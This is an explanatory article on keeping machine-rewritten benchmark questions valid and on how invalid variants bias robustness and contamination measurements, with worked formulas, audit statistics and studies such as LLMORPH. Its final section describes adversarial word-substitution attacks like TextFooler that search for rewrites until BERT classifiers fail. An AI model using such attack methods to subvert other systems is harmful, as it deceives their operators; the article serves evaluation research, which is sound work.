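# Keeping automatically rewritten benchmark questions valid, and how invalid ones distort robustness measurements

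## What a rewritten question is and when it is valid

A benchmark is a set of test questions that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do and compare it with other systems. Many benchmarks for language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, consist of questions with one set answer each. GSM8K, a widely used example, contains grade-school arithmetic word problems whose answers are single numbers. A scoring program compares the model's response to each question with the reference answer, called the answer key, and the share of matches is the model's accuracy. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, defines automated evaluation as scoring "without direct human judgement of correctness for individual test items". Automated scoring is cheap and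 consistent, but it treats faulty questions the same way as sound ones.

Researchers also test models on altered versions of benchmark questions. The original is called the seed question, and each altered version is a variant. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same terms and describes a system that turns benchmark problems into small programs that generate new ones. People can write variants by hand, but GSM8K's test set alone has 1,319 questions, so researchers often use a language model or a fill-in template instead.

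### Why researchers rewrite questions

One reason to rewrite benchmark questions is contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers train language models largely on text from the web, where popular benchmarks also appear. A model trained on a question may reproduce the answer without being able to solve the problem, in which case its score overstates its ability. A new benchmark would avoid this, but rewriting existing questions costs far less. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of GPQA, a set of 448 science questions written by experts, at more than $120,000.

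Rewriting also lets outsiders look for contamination in models whose training data they cannot inspect, which includes most commercial models. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) compares a model's accuracy on the public form of a question with its accuracy on newly written forms that keep the numbers, the facts and the answer. Higher accuracy on the public form suggests, but does not prove, that the model was trained on that form.

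The other reason is to test robustness, meaning whether a model withstands changes that should not matter. Users phrase the same request in many ways, and Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Same Question, Different Answers* that "meaning-preserving rephrasings should yield meaning-preserving outputs". A model that answers one phrasing correctly but fails on an equivalent one is unreliable, whether or not the question was in its training data.

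One experiment can test for both robustness and contamination, but the two purposes favour different rewrites. A paraphrase suits a robustness test well but is a weaker probe for contamination, because a model that has memorised a problem may recognise it in new words. Opoku and Banahene warn that comparing an original with a rewording captures only the advantage tied to the wording. Changing the numbers usually makes a memorised answer useless, but it also tests more than tolerance of wording, because the model has to redo the calculation.

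### Rewrites that keep the answer and rewrites that change it

An answer-preserving rewrite is meant to keep the correct answer the same. Sun and colleagues collected many such techniques. Some replace words with synonyms or rearrange the syntax. Others introduce typing errors, put an irrelevant or scene-setting passage before the question, or translate it into Chinese and back. Evaluators can reuse the original answer key without solving the rewritten questions, but only if the meaning is unchanged.

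In an example from Sun and colleagues, a combination of several rewriting techniques turned the seed question "At what age can you vote?", from the TruthfulQA benchmark, into a longer passage about democratic participation. The rewrite also restricted the question to the United States, which made the original answer key wrong. The new question is clear, and someone who read it without the seed question and the key would have no reason to object to it.

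An answer-changing rewrite alters numbers or conditions, so the correct answer has to be worked out again. In the techniques of this type that Sun and colleagues examined, the language model that writes the new question also supplies its answer. A sound question may then have a wrong answer key because the model solved it incorrectly. Cheng and colleagues have a program compute the key instead, which prevents arithmetic errors, but the program may still calculate the wrong quantity.

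The distinction depends on how the answer key is obtained, not on whether the final number differs. *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a seed question in which James pays $5 for 2 notebooks of 50 pages each, and the task is to find the cost per page in cents. In the variant, a student pays $16 for 4 sketchbooks of 80 sheets each. Every number in the question has changed and the answer had to be recalculated, but it is 5 cents both times. A model that had only memorised "5" would also get the variant right.

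*Beyond Accuracy* (2020), an earlier paper on testing language software, makes a similar division. It separates invariance tests, in which the tester changes an input in a way that should not affect the prediction, from directional expectation tests, in which the prediction should change in a particular way. Both kinds of test borrow from a software-engineering method that compares a program's outputs with one another, and they can work on inputs that have no reference answer. A benchmark variant needs a reference answer, which can also be wrong.

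### The three conditions

A variant is valid if it meets three conditions, which Zhou and colleagues set out for mathematical questions:

- It is well-defined: it states everything needed to fix one task with one acceptable answer or set of answers. Missing conditions, ambiguous wording and an unclear target all break this condition.
- It is feasible: it has a solution that respects the stated conditions and the evident real-world ones.
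- Its answer key is correct.

In *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step*, Shen, Liang and colleagues (2026) define validity for the question alone. A valid question has clear conditions, is well-defined and free of contradiction, and can be solved. They point out that a flawed question cannot have a correct answer. The condition on the answer key can therefore be met only if the two conditions on the question are met, so checking the answers does not remove the need to check the questions.

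The table shows each failure using a short seed question that Cheng and colleagues give as an example. It lists the question with two valid variants and four invented faulty ones.

| Question | Answer key | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob. How many remain? | 3 | Seed question |
| Alice had 5 apples and handed 2 of them to Bob. How many does she have left? | 3 | Valid, answer-preserving |
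| Maria has 9 pears and gives 4 to Tom. How many remain? | 5 | Valid, answer-changing |
| Alice has 5 apples and gives some to Bob. How many remain? | 3 | Not well-defined: the number given away is missing |
| Alice has 2 apples and gives 5 to Bob. How many remain? | −3 | Not feasible: Alice gives away more apples than she has |
| Alice has 9 apples and gives 4 to Bob. How many remain? | 3 | Wrong key: the answer is 5, and the key is still the seed's |
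| After giving 2 apples to Bob, Alice has 5. How many remain? | 3 | Wrong key: the rewording changed the meaning, and the answer is 5 |

The last row is the apple version of the voting question. The rewriter kept both numbers, both people and the gift, but moved the 5 from before the gift to after it. A check that only compared the numbers in the two texts would accept this rewrite.

The error in the infeasible row is typical of templates. Cheng and colleagues turn the apple problem into a sentence with slots, in which one person has *n* apples and gives *k* to another, and a program returns *n* − *k*. The subtraction works for any two numbers, so it could return −3. Their program therefore also checks that 0 < *k* < *n* < 100, and it checks that the two names differ so that nobody gives apples to themselves. The numeric check is slightly stricter than feasibility requires, since a person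 with 5 apples can give away all 5. If the rewriter adds an event to the story, such as Alice then buying *m* more apples, the old program returns the wrong answer and the specification needs a new program that returns *n* − *k* + *m*.

Some infeasible questions break no rule that a programmer would think to write down. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a question that says a week has 8 days and a day has 24 hours, then asks for the number of hours in a week. A program can multiply 8 by 24 and return 192, but they class the question as invalid because it contradicts basic knowledge of the world. Some readers would accept the premise and answer 192, while others would correct it and answer 168, so deciding which real-world conditions are evident takes some judgement. Questions that contradict themselves are a clearer case. Zhou and colleagues reject these even where the requested answer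 follows formally from the premises, and rightly so, since in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction.

Shen and colleagues classify flaws in questions more finely. They check for stray instructions left in the text (such as "please rewrite"), then for language errors, individually impossible conditions (such as a negative area), conditions that conflict, and missing conditions. Impossible and conflicting conditions make a question infeasible. The other flaws, when serious enough to matter, mostly leave it ill-defined.

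### Measured drop and true drop

Researchers usually report the result of a rewriting test as a measured drop, which is accuracy on the seed questions minus accuracy on the variants, as scored. A model that scores 90% on the seeds and 82% on the variants has a measured drop of 8 percentage points.

The same quantity can be computed for a single question. Zhou and colleagues mark a correct response 1 and an incorrect one 0, then subtract the variant's mark from the seed's. The result is 1 if the model solves the seed and fails the variant, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it solves both or neither. When a seed has several variants, Opoku and Banahene subtract the variants' average mark from the seed's. The measured drop is the mean of these differences over the questions, so gains on some questions can cancel losses on others.

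The true drop is the drop that researchers would find if every seed question and every variant were valid. They can only estimate it, by finding the invalid questions and repairing them, removing them or correcting for them. The definition includes seeds because published benchmarks also contain errors, and a faulty seed can lower the seed accuracy from which variant accuracy is subtracted. The difference between the measured drop and the true drop depends largely on the invalid rate, the share of variants that are invalid.

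Even the true drop does not measure contamination alone, because a valid fresh form can still be slightly harder or less natural than the original. Opoku and Banahene therefore split the gap between public and fresh forms into a part due to earlier exposure and a part that the same model would show with no exposure.

Invalid variants distort the measured drop because the scoring program records only whether a response matches the answer key, not whether the question is faulty. If Alice gives away 4 of her 9 apples in one variant but the key is 3, a model that does the arithmetic correctly answers 5 and is marked wrong. If she gives away "some" of her apples, the model may reply that the number is missing, which is also marked wrong. Both responses are appropriate, but the records don't distinguish them from real errors. Faghih and colleagues raise this problem about earlier studies of paraphrasing.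 They note that where nobody had rigorously checked the paraphrases, an inconsistent answer might come from the model or from what they call "meaning drift" in the question.

An invalid variant can raise a model's score instead of lowering it. If Alice has 2 apples and gives away 5, and the answer key is −3, a model that subtracts mechanically is marked correct, while one that points out the problem is marked wrong. An answer key left over from the seed question can be worse, because it rewards a model for reciting the memorised answer, which is the behaviour a contamination test is supposed to expose.

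A scoring program can also mark a correct answer wrong, even when the question is sound and the key is correct, if it fails to recognise that the answer is equivalent to the key. *MMGist* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, lists synonyms, rounding and formatting differences among the causes. The remedy is to improve the scoring program without changing the question.

### Hard questions and deliberately unanswerable ones

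Difficulty is separate from validity. The rules for contributors to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a collection of demanding mathematics questions, require a "unique, well-defined, unguessable answer" and, separately, that few of five named models can solve the question. They also exclude questions on which models fail only through a trivial misreading, such as taking a variable called π for the number π. A better model could find the correct answer to a hard question, but on an invalid one it may score no higher than a weaker model, or may even lose marks because it detects the flaw.

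Scores alone do not distinguish hard questions from invalid ones. A question that every model fails may be very hard, or it may have a wrong key, and somebody has to work through it to find out. A rewrite can also make a question harder while keeping it valid. In another example from Sun and colleagues, the seed question asks for the products of the reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide, and the variant asks how that reaction compares with other acid-base neutralisations in terms of the products formed. The variant may well be valid, but it requires much more knowledge, so a fall in accuracy from the seed to the variant would be poor evidence of either memorisation or sensitivity to wording.

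Some test-makers deliberately write questions that have no answer, to see whether a model notices. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) uses mathematics problems made unanswerable in one of five ways: deleting key information, making it ambiguous, adding unrealistic conditions, adding unrelated objects, or deleting the question itself. *AbstentionBench* (2025) extends the idea beyond mathematics, to questions that rest on a false premise, lack necessary context or have no known answer. A model should decline to answer these questions.

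These questions fail the conditions for a valid variant, but they are legitimate test items because the scoring fits them. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of new problems by mathematicians, includes a part built from submissions that were rejected as contradictory, incomplete or without a unique answer. A model earns the mark there only if it diagnoses the flaw. The question in which Alice gives away 5 of her 2 apples is an invalid variant if its answer key is −3, but it could go into such a test unchanged if the scorer accepts the response that she does not have enough apples.

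## How invalid questions change a robustness score

### The basic calculation

Suppose an evaluator generates 2,000 variants and 5% of them, or 100, are invalid. A model answers 97% of the valid variants correctly, but its responses to the invalid ones match the answer key only 10% of the time, because most of those keys are wrong. The scoring program marks 1,843 responses to valid variants and 10 responses to invalid ones as correct, for a score of 1,853 out of 2,000, or 92.65%. If the same model scored 97% on valid seed questions, the evaluator would report a drop of 4.35 percentage points, although the true drop is zero.

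The general rule needs three quantities. Let *e* be the invalid rate, *a* the model's accuracy on valid variants, and *g* the share of invalid variants on which its response happens to match the key. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − e)a + eg = a − e(a − g)

If all the seed questions are valid, the measured drop exceeds the true drop by *e*(*a* − *g*). The table shows this false drop for the model above and for a weaker one, with *e* = 5% and *g* = 10% for both.

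| | Model at 97% | Model at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy on variants | 92.65% | 67.0% |
| False drop | 4.35 points | 3.0 points |
| Errors on the 1,900 valid variants | 57 | 570 |
| Errors on the 100 invalid variants | 90 | 90 |
| Share of errors that come from invalid variants | 61% | 14% |

The weaker model loses less because it would have missed many of those questions anyway. The last row matters more. Both models fail the same 90 invalid variants, but the stronger one makes so few real mistakes that these variants account for most of its errors. Anyone who reads its failures to find weaknesses will mostly be reading faulty questions.

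The false drop also hides progress. A model that scores 97% on the seeds and has a true drop of 5 points will have a measured drop of 9.1 points. If its developer removes the weakness completely, the measured drop falls only to 4.35 points, so the model still looks fragile.

### How often models match a faulty key

The value of *g* depends on the fault. If a question is sound but its key has an arithmetic error, a good model will almost never produce the same wrong number. If a question has two reasonable readings, the model may pick the intended one about half the time. If the key is left over from the seed question and the model has memorised it, *g* can be higher than *a*, which makes the false drop negative.

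Researchers who repair benchmarks seldom report *g*, but their figures sometimes allow an estimate. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks, removed badly written questions and corrected wrong keys. Of 300 questions from SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, 30 were faulty. The average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 after the repair, so the faulty questions had caused about 14.5 errors, which puts *g* at roughly 50%. Of 300 questions from GSM8K, 27 were faulty, but errors fell only from 10.1 to 5.2, which puts *g* at about 80%. Although the two samples had nearly the same fault rate, the faults lowered average scores by about 4.7 percentage points on SVAMP and 1.5 on GSM8K.

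Both estimates are far above the 10% in the worked example. One reason is that Vendrow and colleagues examined every question that at least one of several models missed, so their faulty questions include many for which most models gave the key's answer. The published keys may also have been in the models' training data. For a machine-written variant with a miscalculated key, even 10% may be too high.

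A physics benchmark gives a third estimate. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review all 50 problems in the condensed matter theory benchmark CMT-Benchmark. They found 30 faulty, repaired 29 and dropped one. Under the same grading procedure, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 61.0% on the original set and 87.2% on the corrected one. If the model is as accurate on the 20 problems without faults as on the whole corrected set, its *g* was about 44%. The same calculation gives 46% for Kimi K3, a strong open model, and 9% for the much weaker Qwen3.8-27B.

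With only 50 problems these numbers are rough, but they suggest that better models are also better at guessing what a careless author meant. If so, the false drop doesn't necessarily grow with accuracy. Correcting the questions raised Qwen3.8-27B's score by 27 points, slightly more than it raised GPT-5.6-Sol's. The share of errors caused by faulty questions still follows the expected pattern, at about 87% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 75% for Qwen3.8-27B. Because *g* differs between models, faulty questions can change the models' ranking as well as their scores. The change in rankings after researchers corrected GSM8K suggests that this happens.

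The physics study's figure of 63% is close to the 61% in the table, but it probably overstates the share of a model's apparent errors that come from faulty questions or keys. Across six benchmarks, the reviewers traced 194 of 308 apparent errors to such faults, 95 to grading mistakes, and only 19 to real errors by the model. But for four of the six benchmarks, they looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. This selection favours faults, because a model is likely to fail every time if the key is wrong, whereas a careless slip may not recur.

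### Faulty seed questions

So far the seeds have all been valid. Now let some of them be faulty too, and suppose that *a* and *g* are the same for seeds and variants, so that the true drop is zero. Subtracting one measured accuracy from the other leaves

false drop = (e_variant − e_seed)(a − g)

With 5% of variants and 2% of seeds invalid, the model at 97% shows a false drop of 2.6 points. If the rates are swapped, it shows a false gain of 2.6 points, which would cancel a true drop of about the same size. This can happen when an evaluator checks the variants strictly but uses seeds from a public benchmark without checking them. Evaluators can avoid the problem by applying the same checks to seeds and variants and scoring only the pairs in which both pass.

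Variants often inherit faults, since a paraphrase of an ambiguous question is usually ambiguous too. If 5% of the seeds are faulty and rewriting spoils 5% of the others, 9.75% of the variants are invalid. The inherited faults affect both the seed and variant scores, so they cancel out, but the new ones create a false drop of 4.1 points.

The effects of invalid seeds and invalid variants cancel only if *g* is the same for both, and contamination can make it differ. Suppose 5% of seeds and 5% of variants are invalid, but the model has memorised the seeds' faulty keys and matches 80% of them, compared with 10% for the variants. The false drop is then 5% × (97 − 10) − 5% × (97 − 80), or 3.5 points. This gap reflects memorisation, but it does not show that the model does worse on valid questions when they are rewritten.

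There is little good evidence on whether derived test sets contain more faults than their originals. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. Instead of relabelling six test sets derived from ImageNet, they took the images on which two models agreed and counted how often the agreed answer contradicted the label. This happened 1.7 to 5.8 times as often as on ImageNet, and they conclude that derived sets "inherit and amplify labelling errors".

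That comparison is weaker than it seems because the study checked the two models' answers against corrected labels on ImageNet but uncorrected labels on the derived sets. By the study's lower bounds, about 2% to 12% of the images on which the models agreed are mislabelled, depending on the set. This is good evidence that the derived sets contain many errors, but not that they contain more than the original ImageNet did.

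### Scores that require every variant to be right

Some robustness measures give a model credit for a seed only if it answers every variant of that seed correctly. This is a reasonable test of reliability, but it makes invalid variants distort the score far more. If each variant independently has a 5% chance of being invalid, the chance that all ten variants of a seed are valid is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of seeds will have at least one invalid variant.

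A model that never errs on valid questions and matches 10% of faulty keys would pass only 63% of the seeds. The model at 97% would pass 47%, compared with 74% if every variant were valid, assuming its own mistakes are also independent. The same variants therefore produce a false drop of 27 points on this measure and 4.35 points in average accuracy. To limit exposed seeds to 5%, the evaluator would need an invalid rate of about 0.5%. Searching for a rewrite that makes the model fail carries the same risk, because the search can easily succeed by finding an invalid variant.

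Independence is a strong assumption when variants come from templates, because a template that asks for the wrong quantity makes all ten of its instances invalid. If 5% of templates have this flaw and the rest are sound, only 5% of seeds are affected, and the 97% model's false drop on the all-ten measure shrinks from 27 points to about 4. But each failure looks worse, because a model that misses all ten instances of a problem appears to have a systematic weakness when the fault may be in the template.

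Shared faults also make the average less certain. If 1,000 variants have an expected invalid rate of 5% and their faults are independent, the actual rate will typically fall within 0.7 points of 5%. If the variants come from 100 templates with ten instances each, and each template's instances are either all valid or all invalid, the typical deviation is 2.2 points, the same as for 100 independent questions.

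Many template faults lie between the two extremes. Without its check on the numbers, the apple template from the previous section makes only some of its questions invalid, so someone who reads just one could easily miss the fault.

### What an audit sample can show

Evaluators rarely have time to read every variant, so they check a random sample. If a sample of 100 contains no invalid variants, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the invalid rate is at most about 3%. If the rate were 3%, a sample of that size would contain no invalid variants about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

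By the rule of three, when *n* checks find no faults, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is about 3/*n*, so a clean sample of 300 gives a bound of 1%. For other confidence levels, the exact bound is 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of being wrong. At 99% confidence, 100 clean variants give a bound of 4.5%. Finding one fault in 100 variants raises the 95% bound from about 3% to about 4.7%.

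The rule assumes that the reader notices every fault. Someone who notices only half of all faults, and finds none in 100 variants, has bounded the invalid rate at 6%, not 3%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of treatments, similarly recommends asking how thorough the search was before interpreting a finding of zero events. A reader may also learn little more from ten instances of one template than from one, so an audit of templated questions should cover as many templates as possible.

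Whether an invalid rate of 3% is low enough depends on the size of the drop the evaluator wants to interpret. For a model at 97%, with *g* at 10% and sound seeds, that rate produces a false drop of 2.6 points. With a clean sample of 100, an evaluator could therefore claim that a 10-point drop is mostly real, but could not rule out that a 2-point drop is entirely false. To rule that out, 3(a − g)/n must be below the measured drop, which requires at least 131 clean variants for a 2-point drop and 261 for a 1-point drop. These figures don't account for sampling error in the drop itself.

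### Checking only the questions that models miss

Looking only at the failures takes less work, since invalid variants distort the score by causing failures. The crudest version deletes every variant that the model misses, which makes accuracy on the rest 100% by construction. A model that scores 97% on the seeds would then appear to do better on the variants, even if its true drop is large. Deleting only the questions that every model misses is less extreme, but it still removes the hardest valid questions along with the faulty ones.

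A more careful evaluator reads the variants a model missed and removes only the faulty ones. If the evaluator makes no mistakes, this inflates measured accuracy only slightly. In the worked example, the evaluator removes 90 invalid variants and leaves the 10 on which the model matched a bad key. Measured accuracy becomes 97.02% for the stronger model and 70.2% for the weaker one.

The reader's mistakes can only raise the model's score, because nobody rereads the questions that the model got right. If the reader wrongly rejects one in five of the valid variants that the model missed, the stronger model's score rises to 97.6% and the weaker one's to 74.6%, which is 4.6 points too high. If the evaluator checks only the variants in this way and not the seeds, the measured drop is too small.

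Medical testing has the same problem, known there as discrepant resolution. A laboratory compares a new test with an older, imperfect one and uses a better method to settle only the cases in which they disagree. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example with 220 patients. The two tests agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. After the better method settles the nine disagreements, apparent agreement rises to 219, or 99.5%. But the new test was right for only 212 patients, or 96.4%, because both tests gave the same wrong result for seven patients.

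In a benchmark, the model corresponds to the new test, the answer key to the older test and the human expert to the better method. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise the model's score but never lower it. The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would improve the apparent result. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* finds that the bias usually, though not always, favors the new test. The remedy is to also check a random sample of the cases where the model and the answer key agree, and adjust the estimate accordingly.

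The physics study has this weakness in its result for HLE-Physics, the physics questions from a very hard benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam. The reviewers read only the 98 of 202 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and excluded 86 of them as faulty. The corrected score of 78.7% is based on the remaining 116 questions, 104 of which they did not read. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model often solved an excluded question correctly even though the answer key was wrong, so they were not simply removing its failures. That is a fair defence of the exclusions, but it doesn't establish how many of the 104 unread questions are faulty. Their result for CMT-Benchmark is more reliable because they reviewed every question.

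### Metamorphic testing and the LLMORPH study

The largest set of hand-checked failures from automatic rewriting comes from software engineering. Metamorphic testing, which T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed in 1998, checks whether related inputs give outputs that are related in the expected way. For example, a tester who doesn't know the square of a number still knows that changing the number's sign should leave the square unchanged (Terragni, 2026, *From Untestable to Testable*). The invariance tests mentioned earlier borrow from this method.

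Under a metamorphic relation, if a given relation holds between the inputs, another must hold between the outputs. For a language model, the input relation might be that one text paraphrases the other, and the output relation that the two answers agree. A violation counts as a fault only if the input relation holds, so if the rewrite has changed the meaning, the test does not show whether the model is robust.

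Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 such relations from earlier research and built 36 of them into a tool called LLMORPH. Some required equivalent answers after a change such as a typing error or a paraphrase, while others required a different answer, for instance after adding a negation. The researchers tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 on question answering, logical inference, sentiment analysis and identifying relationships between people or things in a text. Simple code made the easier changes, and Hermes 2, one of the models tested, made the harder ones. About 18% of the 561,267 test runs, each consisting of an original input and its rewrites, violated the relation.

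The researchers then read a sample of the violations by hand and judged roughly 60% of them to be real faults. (The paper gives the sample size as both 937 and 967, and the more exact rate as 62%.) Faulty rewriting was the most common cause of the false alarms. For example, a relation that called for a misspelling turned "capital of Chile" into "apitpul of Chile". Other false alarms came from errors in comparing the outputs. When asked how Charles I and Charles II were related, a model could correctly answer "son" once and "successor" the next time, and the tool would report an inconsistency. In benchmark terms, a faulty rewrite is an invalid variant and a faulty comparison is a scoring error.

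The LLMORPH result is broadly consistent with the formula. About 62% of its violations are real and the other 38% are false alarms, whereas the 61% in the worked example is the share of the strong model's errors that come from invalid variants. With *e* = 5% and *g* = 10%, false alarms would make up 4.5% of all tests, or a quarter of the failures if 18% of tests fail. To make up 38% of the failures, they would have to occur in 6.8% of all tests. Some false alarms are scoring errors, so the invalid rate needed to explain the rest may not be far from 5%.

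This comparison is limited because the researchers sampled at most three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation that produced very few violations counted as much as one that produced thousands. The 62% is therefore not an estimate for all 99,099 violations. The formula also predicts that false alarms should make up a larger share of better models' failures. GPT-4 had the lowest failure rate, at 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest, at 21%, but the share of real faults was similar for all three models. The sampling makes this a weak test of the prediction.

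Metamorphic tests also miss many errors. In about 27% of the runs, the model's original answer was wrong but the relation held, often because the model made a similar mistake both times. A rewrite that silently leaves the question unchanged also passes any test that requires the answer to stay the same. A low violation rate can therefore mean that the model is consistently wrong or that the rewriting changed nothing.

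Running each failed test again and keeping only the failures that recur filters out many of the false alarms that come from comparing outputs, because the model may phrase its answer differently the next time. It works less well on faulty rewrites, which stay the same in every run. Cho and colleagues repeated every failed test until each had run ten times. Among the violations they had read by hand, 46% of those caused by a faulty rewrite failed all ten times, compared with 21% of the real faults. Keeping only the failures that always recur would therefore roughly double the ratio of faulty rewrites to real faults.

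## Rewrites searched for until the model fails, 2018 to 2025

The calculations so far assume that an evaluator writes the variants before testing the model. In an adversarial attack, a program alters a text, checks how the model responds, and keeps altering it until the model gives a wrong answer. Early attacks on text mainly targeted classifiers, which give each text one of a few labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. In benchmark terms, the original review is the seed, the altered review is the variant, and the label is the answer key, which the attacker assumes still applies.

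### How a word-substitution attack works

Di Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, one of the best-known attacks, in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers adapted to many classification tasks. TextFooler needs only the classifier's outputs. It starts from a text that the classifier labels correctly, then works as follows:

1. It ranks the words by how much removing each one lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label.
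2. For the top-ranked word, it looks up the 50 nearest neighbours in a word embedding, which represents words as lists of numbers so that near-synonyms lie close together. A neighbour must have a similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word, on a scale where perfect synonyms should score 1 and perfect antonyms 0.
3. It tries each neighbour in the text and discards those that change the sentence too much. A second model measures this, and the similarity must be at least 0.878.
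4. If one of the remaining swaps changes the classifier's label, the attack has succeeded and stops. Otherwise it keeps the swap that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found a loophole in the third step. TextFooler compares each new version with the previous one, not with the original, so a text can change a lot through small edits that each pass. When they made it compare with the original at the same threshold, its success rate fell from 85% to 25% on AG News, a set of news articles to sort by topic, and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews. The original sentence check had little effect, since removing it altogether raised the original success rates by less than four points.

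### Why stopping at a failure favours bad rewrites

A swap that changes the classifier's label may keep the meaning and expose a weakness in the classifier, or it may change the meaning so that the new label is correct. The attack counts both as successes because it only compares the output with the original label.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the second kind. A reviewer called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable", and BERT labelled the review negative. TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", and BERT switched to positive. The two words are near-synonyms in a sentence like "I had hardly sat down when the phone rang", but in the review the swap reverses the point. BERT's new label is therefore at least defensible, but the attack counted it as an error.

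The search favours such swaps. It begins with the words that matter most to the label and keeps the replacements that most reduce the classifier's confidence. If the classifier is accurate, those replacements will often change the meaning. A perfect classifier would change its label only when the correct label had changed, so every successful attack on it would be invalid.

The formula in the previous section shows that invalid variants make up a larger share of errors for a strong model than for a weak one, and searching for failures increases that share. On short film reviews, TextFooler queried BERT an average of 77 times per review, and it needs only one success. So even if few of the swaps it tries are invalid, a very high share of the successes it reports can be.

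Comparing attacks by success rate also favors those with looser checks. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than an earlier paper had for GeneticAttack, a similar method from 2018. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods with the same checks, GeneticAttack's did slightly better. Its success rate was 95%, against 91% for TextFooler's, with TextFooler's loose checks, and 12% against 11% with strict ones. TextFooler's higher reported rate had come from its more lenient similarity thresholds.

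### How many altered texts kept their meaning

Morris and colleagues sampled 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack and review collection, and asked ten crowdworkers per attack whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both below the researchers' minimum of 4. Earlier studies had often asked how "similar" the two texts were, which encourages high marks for any pair that differs by only a few words. An automatic grammar checker also detected new errors in 38% of the altered texts.

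The researchers then used further ratings to find the similarity at which people agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved. This was 0.9 for pairs of words and 0.98 for sentences. TFAdjusted, their version of TextFooler with these thresholds and a grammar check, succeeded on 5% to 15% of texts across five datasets, compared with 85% to 95% for TextFooler. The meaning ratings rose to about 4. The word threshold accounted for most of the drop in success rate. Removing the grammar check raised the rate by less than two percentage points, so bad grammar was not the main problem. Bad grammar also doesn't make a variant invalid if the meaning is clear.

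Some of the successful attacks lost under strict thresholds may have been valid, since strict thresholds also block good swaps. Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted some swaps that scored well below those thresholds. Some of the attacks that survived exposed clear errors by the model. For example, BERT correctly labelled the line "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, but switched to positive when "film" became "films".

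Hauser and colleagues estimated the share of valid attacks directly. They took 100 word swaps from each of four attacks on BERT, showed each swap to crowdworkers in a short excerpt, and counted it as valid if its average rating reached 5 out of 7 ("somewhat agree" that it preserves the meaning). For TextFooler, 24% of swaps passed. Most attacks change several words, and the researchers called an attack valid only if every swap in it was valid. If *q* is the share of valid swaps and *p*(*i*) is the share of attacks that change *i* words, then

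share of valid attacks ≈ Σ p(i) × qⁱ

With *q* at 24%, an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, 5.8% if it changes two, and 1.4% if it changes three. Averaged over the numbers of words the attacks actually changed, the estimate was about 4% for TextFooler and about 1% for BAE, the worst attack. The paper's claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning comes from these averages.

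The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they are not, but argue that the estimate is probably too high, partly because readers are less likely to accept several odd words than one. The estimate could also be too low, because if good swaps tend to occur in the same texts, more texts will contain only good swaps. In the extreme case, where each text's swaps are either all good or all bad, about 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid instead of 4%.

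Their definition is also stricter than a benchmark may need, since one bad swap makes an attack invalid even if the answer key is still correct. For example, TextFooler changed "clever bits" to "clever smithereens" in a lukewarm review, which is poor English but leaves the review lukewarm.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested whether the answer key was still correct after reviews were altered. Their 378 participants read reviews, some unaltered and some altered by one of nine attacks, and labelled each one positive or negative without seeing the other version. The labels matched the key for 88.8% of the unaltered reviews and 71.9% of the altered ones, so the attacks account for only about 17 points of the 28% disagreement on altered reviews.

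The nine attacks include the four that Hauser and colleagues studied. The first three columns of figures in the table come from their paper, and the last comes from Dyrmishi and colleagues.

| Attack | Minimum sentence similarity | Swaps that people accepted | Estimated valid attacks | Altered reviews labelled as in the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.878 | 24% | about 4% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | none | 13% | slightly under 4% | 74.8% |
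| BERT-Attack | 0.2 | 7% | under 2% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 0.936 | 3% | about 1% | 55.4% |

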